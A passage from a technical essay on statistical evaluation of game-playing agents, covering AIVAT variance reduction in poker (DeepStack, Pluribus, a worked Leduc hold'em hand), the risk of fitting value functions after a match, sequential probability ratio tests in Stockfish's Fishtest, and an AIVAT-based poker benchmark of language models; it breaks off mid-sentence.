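The simplified DIVAT assumes one bet and one call in every remaining round, which makes it fast enough to compute for every imaginary hand. Imaginary folds did not help on their own but did help when combined with the other two corrections.

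The same approach can evaluate a strategy that never played. Bowling and colleagues used one program's hands to estimate how another would have done against the same opponent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 small bets per hand. Reweighting the recorded hands by how likely the second program was to play them, without any other correction, gave a standard deviation of 62.5. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the first program sometimes takes every possible action. This program didn't, but the measured bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

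The guarantee also requires the evaluator to see the opponent's cards after every hand, including those that ended with a fold. When Bowling and colleagues hid the folded cards and applied DIVAT only to the remaining hands, the estimate was off by 0.08 small bets per hand, a serious error given that strong players aim to win about 0.05. Averaging over the program's own cards showed no significant bias even with the folded cards hidden.

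### Treating a player's own choices as chance

The program's own randomized choices remain a source of noise. A program may bet with some cards 70% of the time and check otherwise, so which it does in a given hand is partly luck. MIVAT doesn't correct for this, and imaginary observations cover only choices that end the hand, so even a perfect value function would leave some variance.

The solution of Burch and colleagues is to treat the choices of a player with a known strategy like cards from a deck. The strategy gives the probability of each action, so the evaluator can add the average value over all the actions the player might have chosen and subtract the value of the one it did choose. The opponent's actions get no correction if their probabilities are unknown. AIVAT combines this with the other two techniques:

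AIVAT score = averaged result + sum of the corrections for cards and for the known player's actions

The corrections also have to average over the private cards that the player could have held, so that they match the averaged result. Let r(h) now be the probability that the player receives cards h and makes its earlier moves with them. Let s(a|h) be the probability that event a, a card or an action, comes next, and V(h, a) the value after it. If the event that actually happened is a*, the correction is

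Σₕ Σₐ r(h)s(a|h)V(h, a) / Σₕ r(h) − Σₕ r(h)s(a*|h)V(h, a*) / Σₕ r(h)s(a*|h)

The first fraction is the average value before the event, and the second is the average value after it. The second accounts for some actions being more likely with certain cards. For example, if a program calls mostly with strong hands, those hands get more weight after a call.

This correction also averages zero. Across the possible hands, event a* has probability Σₕ r(h)s(a*|h) / Σₕ r(h). Multiplying the second fraction by this probability cancels its denominator and leaves Σₕ r(h)s(a*|h)V(h, a*) / Σₕ r(h). Summing this over all possible events gives the first fraction, so the two fractions are equal on average. As before, V can be any function the evaluator fixed in advance.

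### A worked hand of Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player pays 1 chip to enter and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and the players bet again, this time in bets of 4 chips. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher card wins.

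In their example, player 1 has the queen of spades and player 2 has the king of spades. Neither bets in the first round. The shared card is the jack of hearts. Player 1 checks, player 2 bets 4 chips, and player 1 calls and loses 5 chips in total.

To calculate the corrections, suppose player 1 is a simple program that never bets or raises. If player 2 bets after this jack, the program always calls with a jack or a king, and calls a quarter of the time with a queen. The value function is the amount player 1 would win if nobody bet again.

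MIVAT makes two corrections, one for the private cards and one for the shared card. Before the deal the value is 0, since the players are in the same position. With a queen against a king, player 1 wins only if the shared card is the other queen, which is one of the four remaining cards. The value is therefore 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, and the correction for the private cards is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. The shared card is a jack, which makes the loss certain, so the value falls to −1 and the correction is −0.5 − (−1) = +0.5. The MIVAT score is −5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −4.

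AIVAT starts from the averaged result. Player 1 could have held the other jack, either queen or the other king. With the jack it would have won 5 chips, with a queen it would have lost 5, and with the king it would have tied. The four cards are equally likely, but the program calls with a queen only a quarter of the time, so each queen gets a weight of 0.25:

averaged result = (1 × 5 + 0.25 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−5) + 1 × 0) / 2.5 = 1

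The call usually means a better card than a queen, so the averaged result is a gain of 1 chip. There are three corrections:

| Event | Average value before | Average value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 receives a king | 0 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| The shared card is a jack | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Player 1 calls | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 |

Against a king, player 1 loses 0.5 chips on average with a jack or queen and ties with the other king. The average over the five cards player 1 could hold is −0.40. After the jack comes, four cards remain possible: the other jack wins 1 chip, the two queens lose 1 each and the king ties, for an average of −0.25. So this jack was bad for player 1's actual queen but slightly good for player 1's range as a whole.

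Once player 2 bets, a queen loses 5 chips if the program calls and 1 if it folds, for an average loss of 2. The average over the four cards is (5 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Player 1's checks need no correction because the program always checks when it has the choice. The program's own card needs no correction either, because every number in the table already averages over it.

The AIVAT score is 1 + 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.75 = +0.5, although player 1 lost 5 chips. The half chip comes from player 2's bet, the only event without a correction. The bet raised the value of player 1's possible cards from −0.25 to 0.25. Betting the king was a mistake against this program, because the program folds most of the hands that the king beats and always calls with the one hand that beats the king.

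If player 1 had folded, the score would have been the same. Player 1 folds only with a queen, so the averaged result would have been −1 and the correction for folding 0.25 − (−1) = +1.25. These again add up to 0.25 before the other two corrections. The program calls in 62.5% of such situations and folds in 37.5%, so the average correction is 0.625 × (−0.75) + 0.375 × 1.25 = 0.

### What Burch and colleagues measured

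Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em and a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em for each pairing of players. They obtained their value functions by having an algorithm play against itself until it approached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The AIVAT results in the table use only one player's strategy. The first three columns of numbers give the standard deviation in chips per hand.

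| Method | Leduc, self-play | Leduc, dissimilar opponent | No-limit, self-play | No-limit hands for a margin of ±5 big blinds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 3.513 | 5.761 | 25.962 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 4.412 | 21.293 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 1.928 | 4.295 | 16.073 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 0.00643 | 1.437 | 8.095 | 25,000 |

Leduc self-play is the ideal case, because the value function came from the same strategy that both players used. One corrected hand was as informative as about 300,000 uncorrected ones. Burch and colleagues were surprised that knowing only one player's strategy was enough to achieve this. It was probably enough because a player at equilibrium randomizes only between equally good actions, so the opponent's choices barely change the value, leaving little to correct. Knowing both strategies lowered the standard deviation further,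 to 0.00377.

The dissimilar opponent called or raised at random, so values from equilibrium play were often wrong. Even so, one hand corrected with AIVAT was as informative as 16 uncorrected hands. Using the random player's strategy in the correction as well made the result slightly worse, with a standard deviation of 1.782 instead of 1.437. Additional corrections can evidently add noise when the value function fits the players badly. AIVAT estimated the first player's expected score at 0.691 chips per hand, close to the exact value of 0.694, while counting chips gave 0.717.

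No-limit hold'em, the more realistic test, is far too large to solve exactly, so Burch and colleagues took their values from a simplified version that groups many different situations together. The standard deviation still fell by 69%. It fell by about as much, from 26.308 to 8.301 chips, against a much stronger program whose play the value function did not represent.

The last column of the table converts these results into the length of a match. The big blind was 2 chips, so 5 big blinds per 100 hands is 0.1 chips per hand. For a 95% interval of that width on either side, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.1:

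n = (1.96 × 25.962/0.1)² ≈ 259,000 hands without the correction

n = (1.96 × 8.095/0.1)² ≈ 25,000 hands with it

A single control variate with a correlation of 0.95 would achieve this 10-fold saving. More recent implementations do better. *PokerSkill* (2026), which describes a method for getting language models to play poker well, uses a version of AIVAT from the poker service GTO Wizard. The paper reports that this version reduces variance about 30-fold, so 5,000 hands give as precise a result as about 150,000 without the correction.

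### What the correction needs

The evaluator has to know the probability of every chance event. In a card game, the rules determine these probabilities, but few other environments specify them. White and Bowling suggest an alternative for simulated robot football and trading contests, whose randomness comes from a random number generator. An evaluator could record the state of the simulation just before and after each random draw and compute a correction from the difference. The evaluator would still need the average over the draws that could have occurred, and so would have to be able to rerun that step with other random numbers.

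AIVAT also requires the action probabilities of at least one agent. Without them it reduces to MIVAT, which in the no-limit experiment cut the number of hands needed by only a third instead of nine tenths. AIVAT's averages include what the agent would have done with other cards, so a record of its actual play isn't enough. A program that stores its strategy in a table can simply look up these probabilities, but a language model's behaviour would have to be estimated for up to 990 different private hands in the last betting round alone. If the opponent is a conventional poker program, it is much easier to use the opponent's strategy, which is how *PokerSkill* describes the correction, and the language model's probabilities are then not needed.

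How much the correction helps depends on how closely the value function tracks the true expected values. The correction subtracts the estimated luck in full (c is fixed at 1), so a value function that overestimates the luck or otherwise gets it wrong can add more noise than it removes. This happened when Kim and Sandholm trained a value function on only 1,000 hands at a time and applied MIVAT to 10,000 hands of six-player poker. The standard error of the program's win rate rose from 88 to 99 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

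## Two poker programs judged by corrected scores

Researchers have used AIVAT to judge two poker programs, DeepStack and Pluribus, that played against professionals. DeepStack finished far ahead in chips, and AIVAT's correction mainly showed which individual opponents it had beaten. Pluribus finished behind in chips, so the claim that it outplayed the professionals depends on the correction.

### DeepStack against 33 professionals

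DeepStack plays two-player no-limit hold'em and works out its strategy during each hand. It looks a few moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what every possible private hand would be worth at that point. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (*DeepStack*, 2017) trained these networks before the matches on millions of randomly generated situations. The same estimates served as the value function for AIVAT. DeepStack also computes its action probabilities for every hand it could hold, which AIVAT requires.

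The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 finished. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% interval of ±220. The corrected estimate was 486 ± 40. Getting an interval that narrow from chip winnings alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands. Burch and colleagues measured a smaller, tenfold reduction in hands with a simpler program. Schmid links lower variance to better value estimates.

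The correction changed nothing important for the group as a whole, because the uncorrected lead was already more than four standard errors. It made a large difference in the individual matches. The table shows DeepStack's win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, against six of the players who completed 3,000 hands.

| Opponent | Chips won | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
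| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

By chip count, DeepStack had a significant lead in only 4 of the 11 completed matches, and three opponents finished ahead of it. With the correction, its lead was significant in 10, all except the match against Sturc. Running eleven tests makes it more likely that at least one lead looks significant by luck, but all ten results remain significant under Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10 and so on.

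The correction also decided who won the prize money, because the researchers had announced that it would go to the players with the three best corrected scores. Lesnoy had the second-best result in chips among the players who finished on time, but ranked eighth after the correction.

AIVAT can't correct for who played or for how long. The published results imply that DeepStack won about 740 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the 22 players who stopped early, compared with 394 against the 11 who finished. The overall figure of 486 therefore depends on how many hands each group played. It would probably have been higher if everyone had finished, because the players who stopped early would then have played two-thirds of the hands instead of about a quarter.

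### Pluribus: behind in chips, ahead after correction

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. In its main test, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn each day from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

Kim and Sandholm report that Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand before correction, with a standard error of 88. With a big blind of 100 chips, the loss was about 70,000 chips in total, or seven full stacks. After applying AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm (2019) report a gain of 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.0, in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. They conclude from this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus is stronger than its human opponents.

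Both numbers can be right, because the chip count includes the luck of the cards, while the corrected score estimates what Pluribus would win on average. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from −242 to 102, so it is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain. The corrected interval, from −1 to 97, lies entirely inside it. If the expected score is 48, Pluribus would finish behind in about 29% of matches of this length, and by at least 70 thousandths per hand in about 9%, so its luck was bad but not extraordinary.

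A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 208,000 uncorrected hands to detect an edge of 48 with 80% power. The professionals played about 180 hands an hour and shared $50,000 for 10,000 hands, so a match that long would take more than 1,100 hours and cost about $1 million. With the correction, about 17,000 hands would be enough. The actual match was shorter than that and had only about 60% power for an edge of this size, so the estimate of 48 may well be too high.

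In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm combined AIVAT with the baseline method, using another copy of Pluribus as the control program. The humans lost an average of 32.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error was 14.9, lower than the 25.0 in the main test, partly because five of the six players used a known strategy.

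### How far the Pluribus result can be trusted

The main result is close to the threshold for significance. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was profitable, and got a p-value of 0.028. The two-sided test that Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack would give 0.056, just short of significance. A one-sided test is defensible when only a profit would support the claim, but a reader who prefers two-sided tests can fairly call the main result inconclusive. The result of Pluribus's second test is significant by either standard.

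Small choices about the data also matter at this level of precision. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, which Brown and Sandholm left out. Including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers helped build Pluribus, announced a p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.028. A win rate of 50.9 with the same standard error would give 0.021, so the announcement probably includes the extra hands. Leaving them out was stricter because it kept to the planned length and lowered the score.

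The claim that Pluribus is superhuman is harder to justify than the claim that it is profitable. In a six-player game, a program can make money from the weaker players while losing to the strongest. AIVAT can't rule this out, because it needs action probabilities, which the humans could not supply, and Pluribus is barely involved in most of the hands a human plays. With a cruder correction, the professional who played most often won 142 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 86, and Brown and Sandholm draw no conclusions about any individual. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, later played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. According to Facebook AI, he lost 5 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 10, so the match doesn't show which was better.

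Readers in 2019 had little chance to weigh this, because the article gave only corrected scores. Facebook AI wrote that Pluribus "won decisively" and would have earned about $5 per hand at a dollar per chip. Its uncorrected results at those stakes were a loss of about $7 per hand. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that the program won money against the five professionals.

Outsiders can't recompute the corrected score either. Brown and Sandholm released the hands but withheld the code, which they judged too risky to release because people play poker for money. Even Sandholm, who had helped build the program, did not have its action probabilities when he and Kim reanalyzed the same hands in 2026, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards.

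### Fitting the value function to the results

Kim and Sandholm set out to show how badly the correction can go wrong when someone chooses the value function after the match.

Suppose that any of 40 cards was equally likely to come, and that the analyst afterwards lowers the value of the card that did come by 1 big blind. The average over all 40 cards falls by 1/40 and the value after the actual card falls by 1, so the corrected score rises by 39/40. The same change would have been harmless before the deal, because each of the other 39 cards would have lowered the score by 1/40, and together these losses exactly balance the possible gain. After the deal, the analyst knows that none of those cards came. Most situations late in a no-limit hand never recur in 10,000 hands, so the analyst can adjust almost every score separately.

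Kim and Sandholm gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every situation that came up or could have come up in the Pluribus hands. An optimization algorithm first chose these numbers to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. With these numbers, all 14 players, Pluribus and the 13 professionals, appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 thousandths per hand, which is impossible because every chip one player wins comes from another. Pluribus's estimate was 2,062 with a standard error of 25, the same standard error as in the original analysis, so a small standard error does not show that a correction is sound.

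They then fitted two value functions for each player, one to put the average as many standard errors above zero as possible and the other to put it as many below. After only ten optimization steps, the same hands made every player a statistically significant winner under one function and a significant loser under the other, with all p-values below 10⁻⁶³.

Kim and Sandholm say that the original Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no published AIVAT analysis with this flaw. Sandholm helped create Pluribus, so the assurance is not fully independent, but the flaw they describe would require fitting the value function to the match itself. They recommend choosing the value function before seeing the data.

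A value function with a few adjustable weights leaves much less room for manipulation than one with a separately adjustable value for every situation. But an evaluator who tries several reasonable value functions and reports the most favourable result still makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

### Weighting hands by the certainty of their values

The second half of the paper tries to reduce the noise further. A value function learned from data is more reliable in common situations than in rare ones, and some statistical models give an uncertainty along with each estimate. A hand's corrected score is a fixed part plus a weighted sum of estimated values V(h), where h is a situation and c(h) is the weight of its value. If the errors in the values are independent, the uncertainty they add to the score is

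variance from the values = Σ c(h)² Var(V(h))

The main experiment used a more general formula that allows for correlated errors. Kim and Sandholm weight each hand by 1 divided by this variance, so that hands with doubtful corrections count for less. For example, if two independent scores have variances of 1 and 4, their ordinary average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Weights of 1 and 1/4 reduce this to 0.8, the lowest possible for any weighted average. In poker the weights are only approximately optimal, because the formula leaves out the luck that remains even when the values are certain.

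The table shows the estimates for Pluribus in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The Gaussian process and Bayesian ridge regression models supply uncertainties.

| Correction | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −70 | 88 |
| Cards only, White and Bowling's method | −98 | 85 |
| Cards only, Gaussian process, equal weights | −25 | 99 |
| Cards only, Gaussian process, weighted | −22 | 75 |
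| Cards only, Bayesian ridge, equal weights | −80 | 83 |
| Cards only, Bayesian ridge, weighted | 0 | 74 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's action probabilities | 48 | 25 |

Weighting reduced the Gaussian process's standard error from 99 to 75, which corresponds to 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But the unweighted version was noisier than uncorrected chip counts, so the reduction in hands relative to those counts is only about 27%.

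Weighting can also introduce a bias. If the value function is least certain in large pots, and an agent makes most of its profit there, the weighted average will understate how well it plays. Over many hands, the bias is approximately the covariance between weight and score, divided by the average weight. Kim and Sandholm estimate it at only 3 thousandths per hand for the Gaussian process. For Bayesian ridge regression they estimate 80, which accounts for the entire jump from −80 to 0, while weighting reduces the standard error by 9. They argue that the assumptions behind these models make the bias zero, but the estimate of 80 gives reason to doubt this.

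They also think a player is unlikely to be able to exploit the weights, because that would require predicting where the evaluator's value function is uncertain. This offers some protection against cheating, but an accidental bias of 80 is larger than the win rate behind the claim for Pluribus. Weighted scores are therefore better suited to exploratory work than to tests that must support a public claim.

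### What to settle before the first episode

The estimates in the table range from −98 to 48. Most of the differences are within the noise, but an evaluator free to choose among them after the match could report a loss, a tie or a win. To rule this out for any corrected score, in poker or elsewhere, the evaluator has to fix the following before the first episode:

- the value function, or the rule for updating it from earlier episodes only
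- the random events and agent choices that the correction covers, and the source of their probabilities
- any weights, and the way the episode scores combine into one result
- the number of episodes or the stopping rule, and the treatment of surplus or unfinished episodes
- the main score and the significance test, including whether it is one-sided

The evaluator should publish this plan with a date. If releasing the value function would give the agent's developers an advantage, the evaluator can publish only a cryptographic hash of its file for now. The hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the file, so outsiders can check the file against it once the evaluator releases it.

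Evaluators also have to set up the logging in advance. The log must include every random event and, if the correction covers the agent's own choices, the probabilities of the actions the agent did not take, which an ordinary record of play omits. Li and colleagues add that evaluators should record which observations were available when they computed each value, so that others can tell a legitimate update from rescoring after the fact.

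Li and colleagues propose releasing at least the corrected scores and the settings of the test. Others can then recompute the confidence interval, but they can't check whether the value function was fitted to the results. That check, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate task, also requires the uncorrected results, the logs and the value function. Moravčík and colleagues published the corrected and uncorrected scores for every opponent and the complete hand histories, so anyone can see that Sturc finished 515 thousandths per hand ahead of DeepStack and how much of that lead was due to luck, according to the correction.

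## Stopping early without fooling oneself: chess engines and language models at poker

An evaluation plan can leave the number of episodes open, as long as it fixes the stopping rule. The evaluation can then end early when one agent is far better than the other and run longer when the two are close. Chess programmers have long used stopping rules that adapt to the results, and in August 2026 Li and colleagues combined such a rule with AIVAT to evaluate language models at poker.

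### Why the first favourable look misleads

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate if the evaluator looks at it once, after a number of episodes chosen in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false positive. If two agents are equal and the evaluator tests for a difference halfway through and again at the end, the probability of at least one false positive is 8.3%. With ten evenly spaced looks it is 19%, and an evaluator who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually. This is because the lead of one agent over an equal one drifts at random and, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit, including the 1.96 used for a 95% interval.

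Li and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated leaderboard. They took the AIVAT scores of language models that had played poker and shifted each agent's scores to average exactly zero. For each of 2,000 leaderboard entries, they drew 5,000 hands at random from this pool, computed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. They found a false difference in 61% of the entries, and half of these false findings came within 59 hands.

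Shortening the entries to 1,000 hands lowered the rate only to 51%. Early looks account for most of it, because going from 30 to 60 hands changes the average as much, relative to its standard error, as going from 2,500 to 5,000. The distribution of poker results probably raises the rate further. Most hands have small results and a few have very large ones, so an interval computed from a few dozen hands is often too narrow even for a single look.

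### The sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for results that are checked repeatedly. It compares two hypotheses, for example that an agent solves 50% of its tasks or that it solves 60%. After every episode, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, the probability of all the results so far if the rate is 60% divided by their probability if the rate is 50%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The evaluator accepts 60% when the ratio reaches 19, accepts 50% when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another episode.

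The number 19 comes from the error rates. Any series of results that ends with the ratio at 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the 50% hypothesis. If the test is to accept 60% correctly in 95% of cases, these series have a total probability of 95% under the 60% hypothesis, and therefore at most 95%/19 = 5% under the 50% hypothesis. This holds for series of every length, so the evaluator can check the ratio after each episode without raising the error rate.

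In general, if α is the accepted rate of false positives and β the accepted rate of misses, the thresholds for the logarithm of the ratio are

upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, shows a test with thresholds of 2.89 and −2.25, for 5% false positives and 10% misses.

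Wald's test between the 50% and 60% hypotheses takes about 130 episodes on average when either one is true, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 265. Wald's test needs the fewest episodes on average of any test with its error rates, but only if one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. It takes longest when the true rate lies between them.

### Fishtest and the scoring of game pairs

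Fishtest is a public system that tests proposed changes to Stockfish, a free chess engine, on volunteers' computers. It had tens of thousands of processor cores available, according to the 2023 announcement of Stockfish 16. Fishtest plays each changed version against the current one until a sequential test reaches a threshold.

It needs this capacity because most changes barely affect playing strength. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 64%. Between nearly equal players, a one-point advantage raises the expected score by only 0.14 percentage points, and Stockfish's developers look for gains of one or two points.

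As in duplicate poker, the two versions play every opening twice, once with each colour. A win counts 1 point and a draw half a point, so a version scores 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from each pair of games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* calls scoring by pairs the pentanomial model and says it requires substantially less testing than counting the wins, draws and losses of single games.

That saving can be calculated from the published counts. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), from a site that distributes new versions of Stockfish with their test records, lists a test of 203,424 games with 52,600 wins, 52,529 losses and 98,295 draws. If these games were independent, the average score of a pair would have a variance of 0.0646. The actual variance is 0.0296, or 46% of that. In the second test of the same change, with more thinking time, the figure is 42%. Scoring pairs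 therefore cuts the number of games needed by more than half.

In terms of the formula for duplicate poker, the correlation between the two games of a pair is −0.54 in the first test and −0.58 in the second. It is strongly negative because many openings favour one side, and whichever version plays that side tends to win. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* reports that such unbalanced openings are definitely better for testing than balanced ones. To compare sets of openings, the developers recommend having one version play itself with unequal thinking time, for example in 60,000 games with a 30% difference. The best set is the one that reveals the handicap most clearly.

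### From pair scores to a decision

A hypothesis such as "the change gains 2 points" doesn't determine how often each of the five pair scores occurs. Fishtest therefore uses a generalized version of the test, which finds the five probabilities that best fit the results under each hypothesis and computes the likelihood ratio from them. The error rates hold only approximately, though the approximation improves as the thresholds become stricter.

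Fishtest defines its hypotheses in normalized Elo, which measures an advantage relative to the noise. One point is 1/347 of the standard deviation of a game's score, adjusted for the pairing of games. The expected length of a test therefore depends only on the hypotheses and the true advantage, regardless of the openings or the share of draws.

For example, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) records 43,272 games between a version with retuned settings and its predecessor. The new version scored 0 points in 20 pairs of games, ½ in 4,543, 1 in 12,180, 1½ in 4,874 and 2 in 19. It averaged 0.5038 points per game, with a standard deviation of 0.235. Its advantage over an even score, 0.0038, is 0.01617 standard deviations, or 5.6 points of normalized Elo.

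The hypotheses were an advantage of 0.5 points and one of 2.5 points. In standard deviations, these are d₀ = 0.00144 and d₁ = 0.00720. When the advantages are small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately

n(d₁ − d₀)(d − (d₀ + d₁)/2)

where n is the number of games and d the observed advantage. The last factor is the distance between the observed advantage and the midpoint of the two hypotheses. Here the formula gives

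43,272 × 0.00576 × (0.01617 − 0.00432) = 2.95

This is just above the threshold of 2.94, so the change passed.

### How many games Fishtest plays

Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, last edited in January 2026, describes two stages of testing. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes moves to the second, where each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the hypotheses are 0 and 2 points in the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long one. For changes that only simplify the code, the hypotheses are −1.75 and 0.25 at both stages, because the developers accept these changes unless they make the engine weaker. The test records from 2025 and 2026 use the same values.

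Treating the logarithm of the ratio as a random walk gives the chance of passing the short test and its average length:

| True advantage (normalized Elo) | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01% | 59,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 59,000 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs half as many when one of the hypotheses is true, and far fewer when the change is clearly good or bad.

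Test lengths vary widely. A simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) passed the short test after 16,352 games, while a small adjustment in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) took 545,504. A new neural network for judging positions, in *Dev Builds » 20251117-1300* (2025), took a more typical 84,032 games in the short test and 126,420 in the long one.

Developers of weaker engines can't run this many games and don't need to. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 points for engines outside the top 200. Widening the gap between the hypotheses from 2 to 10 points makes a test 25 times shorter, but a change that gains only 1 or 2 points will usually fail it.

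### What the error rates leave out

A change that does nothing passes the short test 5% of the time and the long test about 1.2% of the time, so it passes both about once in 1,700 attempts. A contributor can improve these odds by submitting many variants of one idea. If five variants all do nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test. This is optional stopping on a larger scale, since the contributor stops at the first success. Stockfish advises contributors to stop after four or five attempts.

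The developers also make exceptions. The retuned settings of November 2025 failed the short test after 108,320 games, then passed the long one. Their author explained that the benefit grows with thinking time. That is plausible, but giving changes a second way to be accepted raises the false-positive rate above the calculated one. Contributors may not end a standard test by hand, except to fix a critical bug early on.

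A sequential test also overestimates the gains it accepts. It accepts a change when the results look especially good, so the average at that moment tends to be above the expected score. The Stockfish developers warn that the estimates are unbiased only over all tested changes, including those that failed. They therefore measure progress separately, with matches against an older release, and usually find a smaller gain than the sum of the individual estimates. An evaluator who stops a comparison of agents early should likewise not report the observed difference as if the number of episodes had been fixed in advance.

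The games come from many computers, and the test assumes that the five probabilities are the same on all of them. Fishtest checks this with a statistical test that flags any computer whose results differ too much from the rest. An evaluator who spreads episodes over several servers or hosting services could do the same.

### Language models against a common poker opponent

A chess engine can play 100,000 games on donated computers, but playing as many poker hands with a leading language model would cost thousands of dollars. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) uses AIVAT to reduce the number of hands needed. Each model plays two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that computes its strategy during play and approximates a Nash equilibrium. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands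 over 150,000 hands, while strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

All models play against the same program, so the evaluators don't have to match every pair of models. The program's action probabilities are also available for the AIVAT correction. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third and the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten.

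They had each model play 5,000 hands with stacks of 200 big blinds, which reset after every hand. The models received a text description of the hand so far and had no calculators or other tools. These are some of the results from March 2026, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Player | Corrected win rate | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | $1,915 |
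| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | $142 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | $612 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $403 |

Provost and colleagues call the ± term the standard deviation of the match, but they appear to mean the standard error of the win rate. If so, every model in the table lost by a significant margin, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 is 4.7 standard errors. Over 5,000 hands, Grok 4 was not detectably better than a program that folds every hand.

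The order of the first five models is uncertain. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8. Detecting a true difference of 1.8 with 80% power would take about 275,000 hands from each model and cost roughly $160,000. GPT-5.4 took a total of 636 hours of running time to play just 5,000 hands.

The choice of opponent limits what the benchmark measures. GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to the other player, so it punishes moves that lose money against perfect play but doesn't exploit predictable habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every round to someone who noticed. The language models have similar habits. GPT-5.3, for example, reraised before the shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant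 opponent could infer what it held. A model's score could therefore overstate its general poker strength. More hands or a better correction wouldn't help, because the benchmark would still measure only the expected score against this opponent.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Every model in the benchmark plays 5,000 hands, even if its result is clear much earlier. Li and colleagues address this with AV-AIVAT (anytime-valid AIVAT). It computes AIVAT scores as before but replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each hand. In at least 95% of evaluations, all of these intervals contain the expected score. An evaluator can therefore check the results after every hand and stop for any reason, because the 95% guarantee also covers the interval at the stopping point.

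The main version is only approximately valid, with an error rate that approaches 5% in long evaluations. After t hands, it extends on either side of the average by

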